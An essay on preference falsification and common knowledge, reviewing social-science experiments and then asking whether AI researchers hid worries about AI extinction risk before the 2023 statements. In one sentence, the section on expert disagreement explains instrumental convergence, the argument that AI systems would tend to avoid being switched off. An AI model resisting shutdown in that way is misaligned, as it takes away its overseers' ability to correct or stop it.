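*The 25 percent tipping point for social change*, in Atlas of Science, explains that history happens only once, so nobody can know whether a failed movement would have succeeded with a few more members. The researchers therefore recruited 194 people online and divided them among ten separate communities, where committed minorities of different sizes tried to overturn an established convention. According to Scientific American's *The 25% Revolution*, one group of 20 with four contrarians did not change, while another group of 20 with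 five converted completely.

The experiment shows that one extra person can decide the outcome, as in Granovetter's model. But the participants were agreeing on names for things, and had no unpopular conviction to hide and no career to protect. The result supports the part of Kuran's theory about thresholds but does not test the part about fear. To test whether people hold back an opinion because they misjudge what their colleagues think, a researcher has to find a view that is risky to express, tell some people how many others share it, and see whether they speak more freely than those who were not told.

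## Do people speak differently once others' views are public?

Saudi Arabia was a good place for such a test. By custom, a husband usually makes the final decision on whether his wife takes a job, and in early 2018 only 4 per cent of young married men had a wife who worked outside the home. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, suspected that many husbands did not object themselves but worried what other men would think.

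Researchers recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, and held sessions of 30 men from the same part of the city. On average, each man knew 15 of the other 29. In an anonymous survey, 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers then rewarded them for guessing correctly how many in their session had agreed, and about three-quarters of the men guessed too low.

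Next, the researchers told a random half of the men the true number. Each man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a mobile service that matches women with jobs. Three to five months later, the researchers phoned the men to ask what had happened since.

They also worked with a Saudi survey company that was hiring interviewers for a day from a pool of about 300 women. The women could phone people from home, or interview them in shopping malls for 20 per cent more pay. Before the women chose, the company told a random group of them that 82 per cent of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home.

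| What the researchers measured | Not told the true figure | Told the true figure |
|---|---|---|
| Husbands who signed their wives up for the job service | 23% | 32% |
| The same, among husbands who had guessed too low | 21% | about 33% |
| Wives who had applied for a job outside the home, months later | 6% | 16% |
| Wives who had interviewed for one | 1% | 6% |
| Women who chose the interviewing job outside the home | 18% | 33% |
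| Women who turned up to do it | 15% | 26% |

The correction made no difference to husbands who had not guessed too low, which suggests that it worked by changing beliefs about other men. The effect was just as large among men who had supported women's work from the start, so it probably did not depend on opponents changing their own minds when they heard how many neighbours disagreed with them. The researchers did not ask for the men's opinions a second time, which would have shown whether any had changed.

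The follow-up relied on husbands' reports of their wives' applications and interviews, and its sample was too small to show whether more wives found work.

The men answered the anonymous survey honestly. In the national sample of about 1,500, 82 per cent agreed with the statement when the researchers asked directly, and a list experiment put support at 80 per cent. But many of the men did not mention their view to each other. In another national survey, a large share of respondents said they rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives. These men badly misjudged what others thought, while men who discussed it often were nearly right.

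### When an unpopular opinion turns out to be popular

The husbands in Riyadh changed their behaviour, but nobody recorded what they said to their neighbours. *From Extreme to Mainstream* (Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin, 2017; final version 2020), a study of xenophobia around the 2016 American presidential election, came closer to measuring speech. The researchers offered participants a chance to have money donated to an anti-immigrant cause. Some expected the surveyor to see their decision, and others expected it to remain anonymous.

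At first, people were significantly less likely to accept if they expected their choice to be public. The gap between public and anonymous choices disappeared when participants came to think that Donald Trump was more popular, whether the researchers changed their impressions experimentally or his election victory did.

This gap is close to a direct measurement of preference falsification. The online experiment had 1,600 participants, according to the American Economic Association's *Mainstreaming the extreme* (2020). The Dangerous Speech Project's *New Evidence on Elections and Norm Change* notes that the effect appeared in strongly pro-Trump parts of the country. Participants there learned that people near them agreed with Trump, and the study does not show that news of his popularity elsewhere would have made anyone speak more openly.

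In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether speakers were right to expect a milder reaction, using dictator games in which one participant decides how much money to give another and a small gift is a sign of a low opinion. People were less hostile to someone who had publicly expressed a view they disliked if most people around that person held it. If the person held the view only in private, the views of those around them made no difference. Listeners can apparently excuse an objectionable remark as going along with the neighbours. This makes it less risky for the speaker to be candid, but listeners also learn less about her from what she says.

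Education does not seem to protect people from this pressure. Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin cite earlier research in which American college graduates consistently understated their support for immigration restrictions when interviewers asked them directly.

### Does the news have to be public?

Only half of the men in Riyadh heard the true figure, but hearing it still changed their behaviour. People can therefore respond to a correction that is far from common knowledge. To measure what publicity adds, researchers have to hold the information constant and vary who knows that others have it.

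Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker paired online participants as a butcher and a baker in a game reported in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014). The baker can make dinner rolls for a small, certain profit, or hot dog buns for a larger one, but the buns pay off only if the butcher makes hot dogs. The butcher will do that only if hot dogs are selling for a good price.

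As the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* describes it, bakers learned the price in one of four ways:

- A messenger told the baker, who had no reason to think the butcher knew.
- The messenger told both, but the butcher did not know that the baker knew.
- The butcher also knew that the baker knew, but did not know that the baker was aware of this.
- A loudspeaker announced the price to everyone.

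Thomas said in the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015) that about 15 per cent of players with private knowledge tried to work together, compared with 50 per cent of those with shared knowledge and 85 per cent of those with common knowledge from a loudspeaker announcement. The percentage for private knowledge hardly changed when the researchers varied the payoffs or the number of players. The four experiments had 1,033 participants in total, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*.

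The 50 per cent figure covers both kinds of shared knowledge, so the extra layer in the third arrangement seems to have added little, whereas the loudspeaker added a great deal. With shared knowledge, real players took the risk half the time, although Rubinstein's perfectly rational friends would have refused it without the loudspeaker.

*Common Knowledge Promotes Cooperation in the Threshold Public Goods Game* supports the main result with a larger sample. In its two preregistered studies, 4,111 participants could contribute to a shared pot that paid out only if contributions reached a minimum. They were more likely to contribute when the minimum was common knowledge than when each knew it privately.

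These games do not explain why publicity works. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) point out in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* that a public event might trigger an urge to coordinate without anyone thinking about what others know. They therefore tested people's reasoning directly. In one study, 57 people watched cartoons of two security guards noticing a coffee spill and judged whether a statement with eighteen layers of "she knows that he knows" was justified. When the guards saw the spill in full view of each other, 89.5 per cent said it was. When each guard saw it from behind a bookshelf, 17.5 per cent still said so, although neither guard knew that the other had seen anything. Most people draw the right conclusion from a public event, but a minority treat private knowledge as though everyone shared it.

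Arias (2019), in *How Does Media Influence Social Norms?*, extended the comparison to a subject on which people might hide their opinions, which the butcher and the baker had no reason to do because they wanted the same thing. He studied acceptance of violence against women in San Bartolomé Quialana, an indigenous community of about 2,500 people in southern Mexico. With UNESCO, he produced a 57-minute radio drama in which a loving husband gradually becomes violent.

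The community has a loudspeaker, and the hills stop its sound from reaching some of the houses. Arias used this accident to create four groups:

| | Within the loudspeaker's reach | Outside its reach |
|---|---|---|
| Invited to listen | 96 people, at a community meeting | 59 people, alone with a CD |
| Not invited | 82 people, who could hear the broadcast at home | 103 people, who got nothing |

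The CD had no detectable effect. People within the loudspeaker's reach became less accepting of violence and more supportive of equality between men and women, and they thought their neighbours were less accepting of violence too. These changes did not always depend on people sitting together at a meeting. People also became more pessimistic about whether violence would decline, which Arias had not expected.

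The script told listeners that "citizens of Quialana believe that beating women is wrong", so people with the CD also heard a claim about their neighbours. It did not sway them, whereas a private correction changed behaviour in Riyadh. One possible reason is that the men in Riyadh received a count of real answers from people in their own session, while the CD listeners heard a line in a play. Hager, Kazakbaeva and colleagues (2025) offer another in *Mutual Knowledge of Social Norms and Political Behavior*, arguing that someone who learns the truth privately may keep conforming if she believes everyone else still has it wrong.

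Arias's evidence is suggestive but limited. With 59 people in the CD group, he could easily have missed a modest effect. Whether people could hear the loudspeaker depended on the hills, not random assignment, although he found the two areas similar in the characteristics he measured. He also relied on what people told an interviewer, and someone who has just learned that the village condemns violence may give the approved answer whether or not her own view has changed. Even so, a change in what people will say to a stranger is relevant to whether they break a silence.

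### What an authority's word changes

The extinction statement was public, but it also came from people with unusual standing. Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck studied a signal from an even stronger authority in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (2017). In June 2015, the United States Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples had a right to marry. Before the ruling, Tankard and Paluck gave more than 1,600 people an article saying either that the court would probably rule in favour or that it probably would not, according to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*.

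Readers of the favourable version thought that more of the public supported gay marriage, and they became more supportive themselves. Tankard and Paluck questioned a group of 1,063 people five times between March 2015 and four weeks after the real ruling. After the ruling, people's estimates of public support rose but their own opinions did not change, as members of the research group explain in Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?*.

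People's perception of the norm changed while their private opinions did not, as one would expect from a purely reputational account. But everyone in the five-round study experienced the ruling, so there was no comparison group, and other events in those months could have contributed. The researchers also did not measure whether anyone began to speak more openly about gay marriage.

Other studies found that opinions moved, though not always in the direction of the ruling. A team led by Caroline Tolbert interviewed 503 Iowa voters just before and after their state's supreme court allowed gay marriage in 2009. Younger, non-religious and Democratic voters were the most likely to become more supportive, while firm social conservatives did not change their views, according to Pacific Standard's *If It’s Good Enough for the Supreme Court…*. The McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization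 associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S.* reports that anti-gay bias fell faster in states that had legalised gay marriage themselves. *Homonegative attitudes after Obergefell v. Hodges* (Turnbull-Dugarte, 2020) compared survey interviews that happened to take place before or after the US Supreme Court's ruling, and concluded that news of it made Israelis more hostile to homosexuality. People seem to be more influenced by an authority they regard as their own.

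### Why a larger crowd can keep people at home

Students in Hong Kong became less bold when they learned that others agreed with them, the opposite of what the evidence above suggests. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as strategic games*, asked university students whether they planned to join an upcoming protest against authoritarian rule and how many others they expected to go, and rewarded accurate guesses. One day before the protest, the researchers gave a random subset of the students truthful information about others' plans and then asked for a second estimate.

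Some students learned that they had guessed too low, and others too high. Those who raised their estimate of the turnout became less likely to go, and those who lowered it became more likely to go.

This result deserves a good deal of weight. The students faced a real political decision with possible consequences, and the researchers gave true information to a randomly chosen group of them. The researchers also measured the students' beliefs before and after, so they could confirm that the information had changed those beliefs. Few of the experiments with more encouraging results have all of these strengths.

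Economists call actions strategic complements if people are more willing to act when others do, and strategic substitutes if they are less willing. Cantoni and colleagues titled an earlier draft of their paper *Are Protests Games of Strategic Complements or Substitutes?*. Threshold models assume complements at every level of participation, because in them a person who will join once 30 per cent have joined will also join at 60 per cent. Kuran's model does too, partly because he left out any effect that one person might have on the outcome.

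Restoring that effect can reverse the result. Suppose critics divide a hypothetical 12 points of hostility equally among everyone who speaks. A worried researcher gains 5 points, also hypothetical, from helping to put the case to the public, but only if fewer than ten others have done so, because she thinks that after ten the public has heard it.

Learning that more people have spoken can first lead her to speak and later lead her to stay silent. If one other person is speaking, she would take half of the hostility, or 6 points, so she stays silent. If three others are speaking, her share falls to 3 points, so she joins them. If ten others are speaking, her share is only about 1 point, but she stays silent because she has nothing left to gain by speaking.

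Which side of this hump a person is on depends on what was holding her back. Someone who fears the reaction needs others to join her, while someone who mainly minds losing an afternoon would rather others went in her place.

This explanation fits a march of thousands slightly awkwardly, since one more student makes little difference whether the crowd is large or small. Students may still feel more needed when they expect a poor turnout, or take more pride in being among the few who came. The protest was also part of a continuing movement, so a student who stayed at home could go next time. The experiment measured attendance, but a student who skipped the march because it would be large may well have defended it more freely in conversation.

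### How well do corrections hold up elsewhere?

People often misjudge one another's views. *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action*, a 2024 article by Andre and others, describes a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Sixty-nine per cent said they would give 1 per cent of their income to fight climate change, but on average respondents guessed that only 43 per cent of people in their country would. Our World in Data notes that respondents guessed too low in every country.

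However, people can say yes to a survey without paying anything, so a respondent who thinks about what her neighbours would really pay has some reason to guess low. The survey also measured the misperception but did not test what correcting it would do.

The misperception found in Saudi Arabia also largely appears among male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh. But *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* reports markedly different patterns on questions about how a mother's job affects her family. Majority support for a general principle is therefore weak evidence of opinion on the details, which is a reason for caution about statements that cover only the principle.

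The evidence that corrections change behaviour is much more mixed. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging*, Papakonstantinou, Flecke and colleagues (2025) combined randomised trials of efforts to improve people's health by telling them what others do or approve of. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish successful trials, they concluded that such messages do not improve health behaviour.

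That should lower confidence that publishing a number will change what people do, but it is weaker evidence against the idea that publishing one frees them to speak. Few of the trials checked whether the message had changed what people believed about others, and in Riyadh the correction worked only on men whose beliefs were wrong. Also, many people who drink too much or skip the gym don't keep doing so out of fear of what others would say if they stopped.

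A meta-analysis of tobacco programmes, summarised by The Communication Initiative, is more favourable. Programmes that corrected misperceptions had effects about 0.2 standard deviations larger than those that did not. This difference is small, and the programmes also differed in other ways. Role models were associated with a larger difference, about 0.35 standard deviations.

### From husbands and students to named experts

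None of the people in these experiments signed a controversial claim that their whole profession could see. The American participants who hesitated over a donation were worried about one surveyor, whereas a scientist's next employer can find her signature years later. Because she has much more at stake, she may be hiding more of what she thinks than they were, so a public statement could lead her to reveal more. But she may also need much stronger reassurance before she speaks. The experiments do not show which effect is larger.

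The information differs too. In both of Bursztyn's studies, people were reacting to news that a view had wide support around them. A man in Riyadh learned how many of the 30 people in his session agreed with him, and so how many did not. Readers of the extinction statement saw more than 350 names, but no count of the people who had refused to sign or had never been invited. They could tell that more than a handful of experts were worried, but not whether most were. A list can still help someone who needs only a few allies, but a researcher who will not speak until most of her department agrees would learn more from a survey.

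How much a list can correct people's beliefs about their colleagues' views also depends on how much they already talk to each other. If the pattern in Saudi Arabia applies to laboratories, people who regularly argue about extinction should know fairly well what their colleagues think, and a list would tell them little. The largest effects should occur where the subject hardly ever comes up.

An expert's statement can also change other experts' minds. The count in Riyadh contained no expertise, so it gave a husband little reason to think he was wrong about women's work. Hinton's signature can reassure a younger researcher that she is not alone, but it can also change her own view. The experiments on husbands and voters mostly concern reassurance, and do not show how much of an expert statement's effect would come from changed minds.

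The Hong Kong result applies more strongly to famous experts than to students, because a single famous expert can affect the outcome. A Turing Award winner who thinks that nobody else of his rank will warn the public has a strong reason to do it himself. Once several have, he can go back to his research without feeling guilty. Adding a name to a finished sentence takes a minute, so he gains little by leaving it to others. The temptation is much greater with testifying to a parliament or writing a detailed argument, which can take weeks. A successful statement could therefore make it easier for many experts to mention their worry in passing, while giving some of them a reason to leave the harder work to the people already doing it.

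## Was there a silence about AI risk before 2023?

Hendrycks based his description of the extinction statement as a "coming-out" on private conversations that nobody else can check. Evidence from before 2023 is more useful, because the statement's success cannot have influenced it.

The best-known argument that embarrassment suppressed concern about AI appears in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky published in October 2017. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can.

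### Smoke under the door

Yudkowsky started from an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, published in 1968. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke slowly entered the room. The smoke was reported by 75 per cent of students who were alone, but by only 10 per cent of those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. The psychologists also tested eight groups of three real students. In five of them nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough.

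He attributed this to pluralistic ignorance. Nobody wants to look panicky, so each student tries to appear calm while checking the others, who are doing the same. A fire alarm ends this by creating common knowledge, after which people can leave without embarrassment. Yudkowsky pointed out that an alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. If people hesitated over smoke because they doubted there was a fire, they should hesitate even more over an alarm. He concluded that people misread their own hesitation and are really afraid of looking foolish.

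In his view, AI will never provide such an alarm, because people will be able to dispute every sign that AGI is close. When a computer program beat a champion at the board game Go, observers could conclude either that AI had advanced or that Go was easier than they had thought. Even inventors misjudge how close they are. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he and his brother flew two years later. Anyone who waits until it is respectable to worry will therefore wait too long. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quoted a passage that includes the sentence "You can either act despite that, or not act."

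Yudkowsky denied that any advance in AI would make it common knowledge that AGI was near. The organisers of the extinction statement only wanted to make it common knowledge that respected people were worried. This was easier because it did not require anyone to agree on what the latest system showed about AGI.

Yudkowsky's essay contains little evidence that researchers were hiding their views. He described a conference panel on which most of the famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, while two "stayed quiet and let others take the microphone". From the audience, he asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two panellists answered, much more tentatively than they had spoken before. This suggests that some researchers sounded surer in public than they were. But Yudkowsky did not report what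 the two quiet panellists thought, and they may have been worried, undecided or tired of the subject.

He also blamed social pressure for the fact that researchers in a survey gave a much later date for machines taking over every occupation than for machines doing every task. A commenter on the essay suggested instead that the people asked about every occupation may have wanted their answer to be consistent with the dates they had just given for several individual occupations.

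### Is embarrassment really the obstacle?

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI and surveys researchers about it, wrote a long reply in 2021. She accepted that people do less about a risk when others are watching, but not that they do nothing until an alarm frees them to act. In her experience, one person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another says yes, a third gets up to look, and the group gradually becomes more worried or less.

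Grace doubted that real fire alarms work as Yudkowsky said. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment in which an alarm also rings, the person who is alone gets up to investigate, but those sitting with actors stay where they are. In another film, people who hear an alarm wait until someone in a vest tells them to leave, and then respond quickly. This behavior would be hard to explain if an alarm made it common knowledge that leaving was not embarrassing. The fragility of common knowledge also counts against the theory, because anyone who knows that people sometimes ignore alarms cannot be sure how others will interpret a particular one.

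She thought that alarms help mostly by alerting people who are asleep or have not noticed the fire. They can also carry the authority of a university or fire brigade, make an unbearable noise, or give nervous people something to point to other than their own judgement.

The smoke experiment is weaker evidence of embarrassment than Yudkowsky suggested. Groups reacted less than individuals, but this does not show that the groups were wrong, because three people's impressions are better evidence than one person's and the room was in fact safe. The students told the psychologists that they had decided it wasn't a fire, not that they had been hiding their fear. Many thought the smoke was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Almost all said they had paid little attention to the others.

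Grace also cited an earlier experiment by the same psychologists, in which people were slower to respond to an emergency if they knew that others were aware of it, even though the others could not see their response. Fear of looking foolish to the others does not easily explain this.

If the students sincerely believed that the smoke was steam, they were not falsifying their preferences. Their neighbours' calm had changed what they privately believed, as in an informational cascade. Something similar may have happened to AI researchers. A young scientist who saw that her seniors were relaxed about AGI may have relaxed too, leaving her with no hidden worry that a public statement could bring out. Grace did not consider the students' accounts decisive, because someone anxious not to seem scared may convince herself that the smoke is steam. In the film of the repeat experiment, the people sitting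 in groups do not look entirely at ease.

She herself suggested that people avoid standing out in general, and that looking frightened is only one way to stand out. She listed acts that feel about as hard to her as leaving a smoky room but wouldn't make anyone look scared, such as wearing a cape in public, or proposing an Italian restaurant to a large group already walking to a Japanese one. She called people "groupstruck" if the presence of observers hampers them in any way.

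Grace found it plausible that people stay in the room because leaving amounts to asking the others to follow, and it is painful when nobody does. This explanation and Yudkowsky's lead to different predictions about a person who says, "I'm just going to go outside because I'm an unreasonably cautious person". If the person mainly fears looking scared, as Yudkowsky suggested, saying this should make leaving harder. If she mainly fears a failed attempt to lead, it should make leaving easier, because she is no longer asking anyone to follow. Grace guessed that it would be easier, but she had not run the experiment.

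If the second explanation is right, an AI researcher might find it fairly easy to admit over coffee that AI worries her, and much harder to tell a meeting that her laboratory should change its plans. Her colleagues would know she was worried, but she would still seem silent when the laboratory made decisions.

Grace also observed that people express many fears without embarrassment, often on little evidence. She thought they do so because they care mainly about criticism from their own side. Once a group has taken up a concern, its members win approval for expressing it and can ignore mockery from outsiders. By 2017 such a group had already formed around concern about AI, and it included MIRI and its readers. In that group, being relaxed about AI may have felt more awkward than being alarmed.

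### What could free people without an alarm

According to Grace, several ordinary things make it easier to act on a worry. Someone can go first and accept the embarrassment, and she guessed that the step from nobody to one person often matters most. Others can provide evidence for a worried person to cite, so that she isn't defending only her own judgement. An authority can require caution, ideally through rules written long before anyone could look scared. People can also talk in smaller groups. Five hundred people who hear an alarm in one auditorium may all sit still, but if they are in a hundred rooms of five, some groups will probably leave and the rest may see them go.

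She gave examples of dangers that people acted on without a single decisive alarm. A few scientists became concerned about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and the concern grew until it led to the Asilomar conference, although other scientists opposed them to the end. A 1976 report by the United States National Academy of Sciences seems to have prompted national bans on the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, but smaller groups had already become worried and investigated the problem.

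Grace's account makes the extinction statement look less necessary, because concern could grow without it, but more promising, because its signers had already spoken up and a worried researcher could cite them. Grace had suggested that news of Stephen Hawking calling AI a problem was more like a fire alarm than any technical advance was, because someone else had taken responsibility for judging the danger.

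### What language researchers expected of one another

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023) measured what researchers thought their colleagues believed, which neither Yudkowsky nor Grace did. It covered natural language processing (NLP), the field of getting computers to handle human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, about six months before the release of ChatGPT.

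Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 belonged to the target group, researchers who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. These 327 were about 5 per cent of all such researchers. Respondents said whether they agreed with each of a series of statements, then guessed what share of the target group would agree by choosing one of five bands, each 20 percentage points wide. The figures below exclude people who took no side.

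| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding AGI and its risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
| Recent work on large models is a significant step towards AGI | 57% | 57% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% |
| Automation by AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution | 73% | 57% |
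| Most NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |
| NLP researchers should draw more on other disciplines | 82% | 53% |
| Larger versions of existing methods will solve practically any important problem in the field | 17% | 47% |

Pluralistic ignorance should appear as a gap between the two columns. The last four rows show that the survey could detect such gaps, some of them large, but on the question about catastrophe the gap is one percentage point. This does not fit Hendrycks's claim that AI researchers underestimated the number of "doomers", since the NLP researchers expected, on average, that more than a third of their colleagues would consider an AI catastrophe plausible.

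The average guess can be accurate even when many individual guesses are not. Michael and colleagues report that, over the whole survey, individual guesses missed the true figure by about 20 points on average. On whether governments should regulate NLP systems, 41 per cent agreed and the average guess was 35 per cent, yet 31 per cent of respondents chose the lowest band, 0 to 20 per cent. Guesses about catastrophe could have been just as scattered. The researchers counted each band as its midpoint, so if 55 per cent of people had chosen the lowest band and 45 per cent the band from 60 to 80, the average would also have been 37 per cent. More than half the field would then have seriously underestimated how common the view was.

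The average also includes everyone who answered, but a theory of silence depends on what the worried third expected. If they guessed 15 per cent and everyone else guessed 50, many of the worried people may have felt nearly alone.

Some respondents may also have guessed near 50 per cent because they had no idea what the field believed. Such guesses look well informed on any question that splits the field roughly in half, so the accurate guesses about AGI are weak evidence that respondents knew the field's views. The average guess about catastrophe is harder to explain this way. It is well below 50 per cent and among the lowest in the survey, so respondents must have had some idea that this was a minority view.

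The sample may have been better informed than the field as a whole. About three-quarters of respondents followed NLP discussions on Twitter, where people openly argued about AGI. Americans made up 58 per cent of the sample but 35 per cent of the members of the main professional association, while researchers from Asia and the Pacific made up 8 per cent of the sample and 26 per cent of the members. The survey therefore provides little evidence of what researchers in that region expected their colleagues to think.

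The question's wording makes it harder to say how many people were worried. Some respondents called "all-out nuclear war" far too strong and said they would have agreed to something milder, so the question missed some serious concern. It also counted some people who were not thinking of runaway AI. One of the organisers wrote in *Survey of NLP Researchers*, an online summary, that respondents interpreted the question in many ways, including an AI system that fails in unfamiliar conditions and launches weapons by mistake. A reader replied that "plausible" might mean a chance of 1 per cent or more to one person and "not completely impossible" to another.

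About 23 per cent of respondents thought both that an AI catastrophe was plausible and that NLP research would do more good than harm in future. Someone who holds both views may never raise the subject simply because she isn't alarmed by it.

The survey had already done part of what the extinction statement was meant to do. Michael and colleagues wrote in 2022 that NLP researchers knew AGI was controversial, and that the survey now let them know that they knew. Researchers in the field could cite a number when arguing with colleagues months before the extinction statement came out.

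### Three reasons for saying nothing

A researcher who never mentioned extinction before 2023 may have feared for her reputation, barely known the arguments, or found them weak. Outsiders can't tell which reason applied, but a list of famous signatories affects each kind of researcher differently. It reassures those who were afraid, and it may prompt those who barely knew the arguments to read about them. Those who disagree are only left wondering why so many clever people are wrong.

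There is good evidence that many AI experts were unfamiliar with basic arguments for expecting trouble from advanced AI. Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Only 21 per cent had heard of one such argument, instrumental convergence, which is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas, though 78 per cent of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

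Field's results date from after the 2023 statements, when AI risk was much more prominent. Experts were probably no more familiar with the arguments before then. But low familiarity may be a result of low concern as well as a cause of it, because people who find a worry silly don't usually read up on it. Experts would not necessarily become worried if they knew the arguments.

Many researchers openly disagreed. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese technology company Baidu, said in 2015 that worrying about evil killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, argued against the alarm in several articles. The forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni* lists assumptions behind one of these articles, including that human-level AI is not close, that its dangers are very improbable, and that there will be ample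 time to react after the first warning signs. Etzioni had published these claims under his own name, where opponents could dispute them, and they give no sign that he was hiding a worry.

Remarks such as Ng's also show why a worried researcher might have kept quiet. A doctoral student who hears a leading figure compare her concern to overpopulation on Mars learns that he may think less of her for holding it. Michael and colleagues gave a more general example, in which a young researcher avoids a topic she thinks is important because she expects reviewers not to value it. They offered this as an illustration and did not count how many researchers it described.

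The best-known first-person accounts are evidence against the idea that fear of colleagues kept experts silent. Hinton told the New York Times in May 2023, when his departure from Google became public, that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He had changed his mind, so he was not revealing a belief he had long hidden. He also said he had left to discuss the dangers without considering how this would affect Google, which suggests that his job may have held him back once he was worried.

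Bengio, by contrast, has said that he came across the arguments years earlier but paid them little attention, partly because he wanted to feel good about his work. This is closer to the student who decides that the smoke is steam than to one who sees a fire and pretends not to. Both men gave these accounts after changing their position, so their memories may be inaccurate. But people who exaggerate after the event usually claim that they were worried early, and neither man claimed that.

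### Nine years of public warnings

The claim that people could not voice the worry also has to account for the many who did. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book arguing that the danger should be taken seriously, and that December Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. In February 2015, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He, at least, was not revealing a hidden view when he signed the extinction statement more than eight years later.

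AI researchers also signed statements. In January 2015, Hinton, Bengio, Hassabis and LeCun were among the signers of an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which called for research to make AI robust and beneficial while avoiding "potential pitfalls". LeCun later refused to sign the extinction statement, so the 2015 letter was evidently mild enough for someone who did not share that fear. The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, which Bengio and Hassabis signed, went further and said that people should plan for catastrophic or existential risks from AI. But this was one of 23 principles, and a signer could support the list without drawing attention to that one.

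Several of the people who wrote the boldest warnings did not depend on machine-learning colleagues for their careers. Hawking was a physicist, Bostrom a philosopher and Altman an investor. Their example helped a young machine-learning researcher less than Hinton's did, because her colleagues could reply that these people did not build the systems they were warning about. The warnings therefore show that the subject was not taboo among the public or at the top of the technology industry, but they don't show whether it was awkward to raise in an ordinary university department.

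### Who kept quiet out of fear?

The heads of the AI companies are unlikely to have been hiding concern about AI risk, since some had stated the danger publicly for years. The many researchers who thought AGI was distant were saying what they believed. Most people who worked on AI safety also spoke openly, at least among colleagues who shared their interest.

The survey makes a hidden majority among NLP researchers unlikely. At most about a third considered an AI catastrophe plausible, on a generous reading of the word, and researchers on average knew this. But a researcher can know the right number and still be afraid to speak. If she correctly believes that 36 per cent of her colleagues agree with her, but will speak only if at least 50 per cent do, she will stay silent.

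The people most likely to have kept quiet from fear are therefore worried early-career researchers in departments where senior staff found the subject ridiculous, and company employees who did not know how their managers would react. Both groups had something to lose and few allies nearby. The evidence that they existed is mostly indirect, and nobody compared what they said openly with what they thought privately before 2023, as researchers did with the husbands in Riyadh. Their number could be anywhere from a few dozen to a large part of the worried third.

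## Did AI experts speak more freely after 2023?

Within a few weeks in the spring of 2023, several of the most respected people in AI began to warn publicly about human extinction. Any of four events could have prompted these warnings.

| Date in 2023 | Event | Experts who spoke up around then |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | OpenAI released GPT-4 | Hinton, still at Google, told CBS on 25 March that it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity |
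| 22 March | The Future of Life Institute published the pause letter, which asked for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Bengio signed it, as did Stuart Russell, a textbook author who had given similar warnings for years |
| 1 May | The New York Times reported that Hinton had left Google | Hinton gave a series of interviews about the danger, and on 22 May Bengio published an essay on how AI systems might go rogue |
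| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety released the extinction statement | Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it, though none of them had signed the pause letter; a month later the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, long a sceptic about such systems, said that their progress terrified him |

Hinton and Bengio had both spoken out before the extinction statement appeared, and Altman had been giving warnings for years, so the statement cannot be what freed them to speak. If it made speaking easier for anyone, it was probably for less prominent signatories or people who had not signed.

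Hinton had held back for a time after changing his mind about how soon AI might overtake people. He did not sign the pause letter, and he explained in May that he had not wanted to criticise Google or its competitors publicly until he resigned.

### Did quieter researchers follow?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, thought AI experts were starting to speak more freely. In an online note in mid-2023, he observed that many more senior people were signing statements and speaking up, and that this made it easier for researchers who had been concerned but silent to do the same. This is how a reputational cascade should look to someone close to it. However, he gave no names or numbers, and because he worked among people who took the risk seriously, he was more likely than most to meet researchers who had just started speaking up.

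He wrote the note to caution colleagues who were pleased with the publicity. He thought that most AI researchers probably still did not see extinction as a serious, imminent concern, and that LeCun's "silent majority" of sceptics was probably real. Hendrycks believed that many colleagues were hiding their worry, while LeCun believed that most thought the worry overblown and had not bothered to say so. Both could be right if the worried researchers were a large minority.

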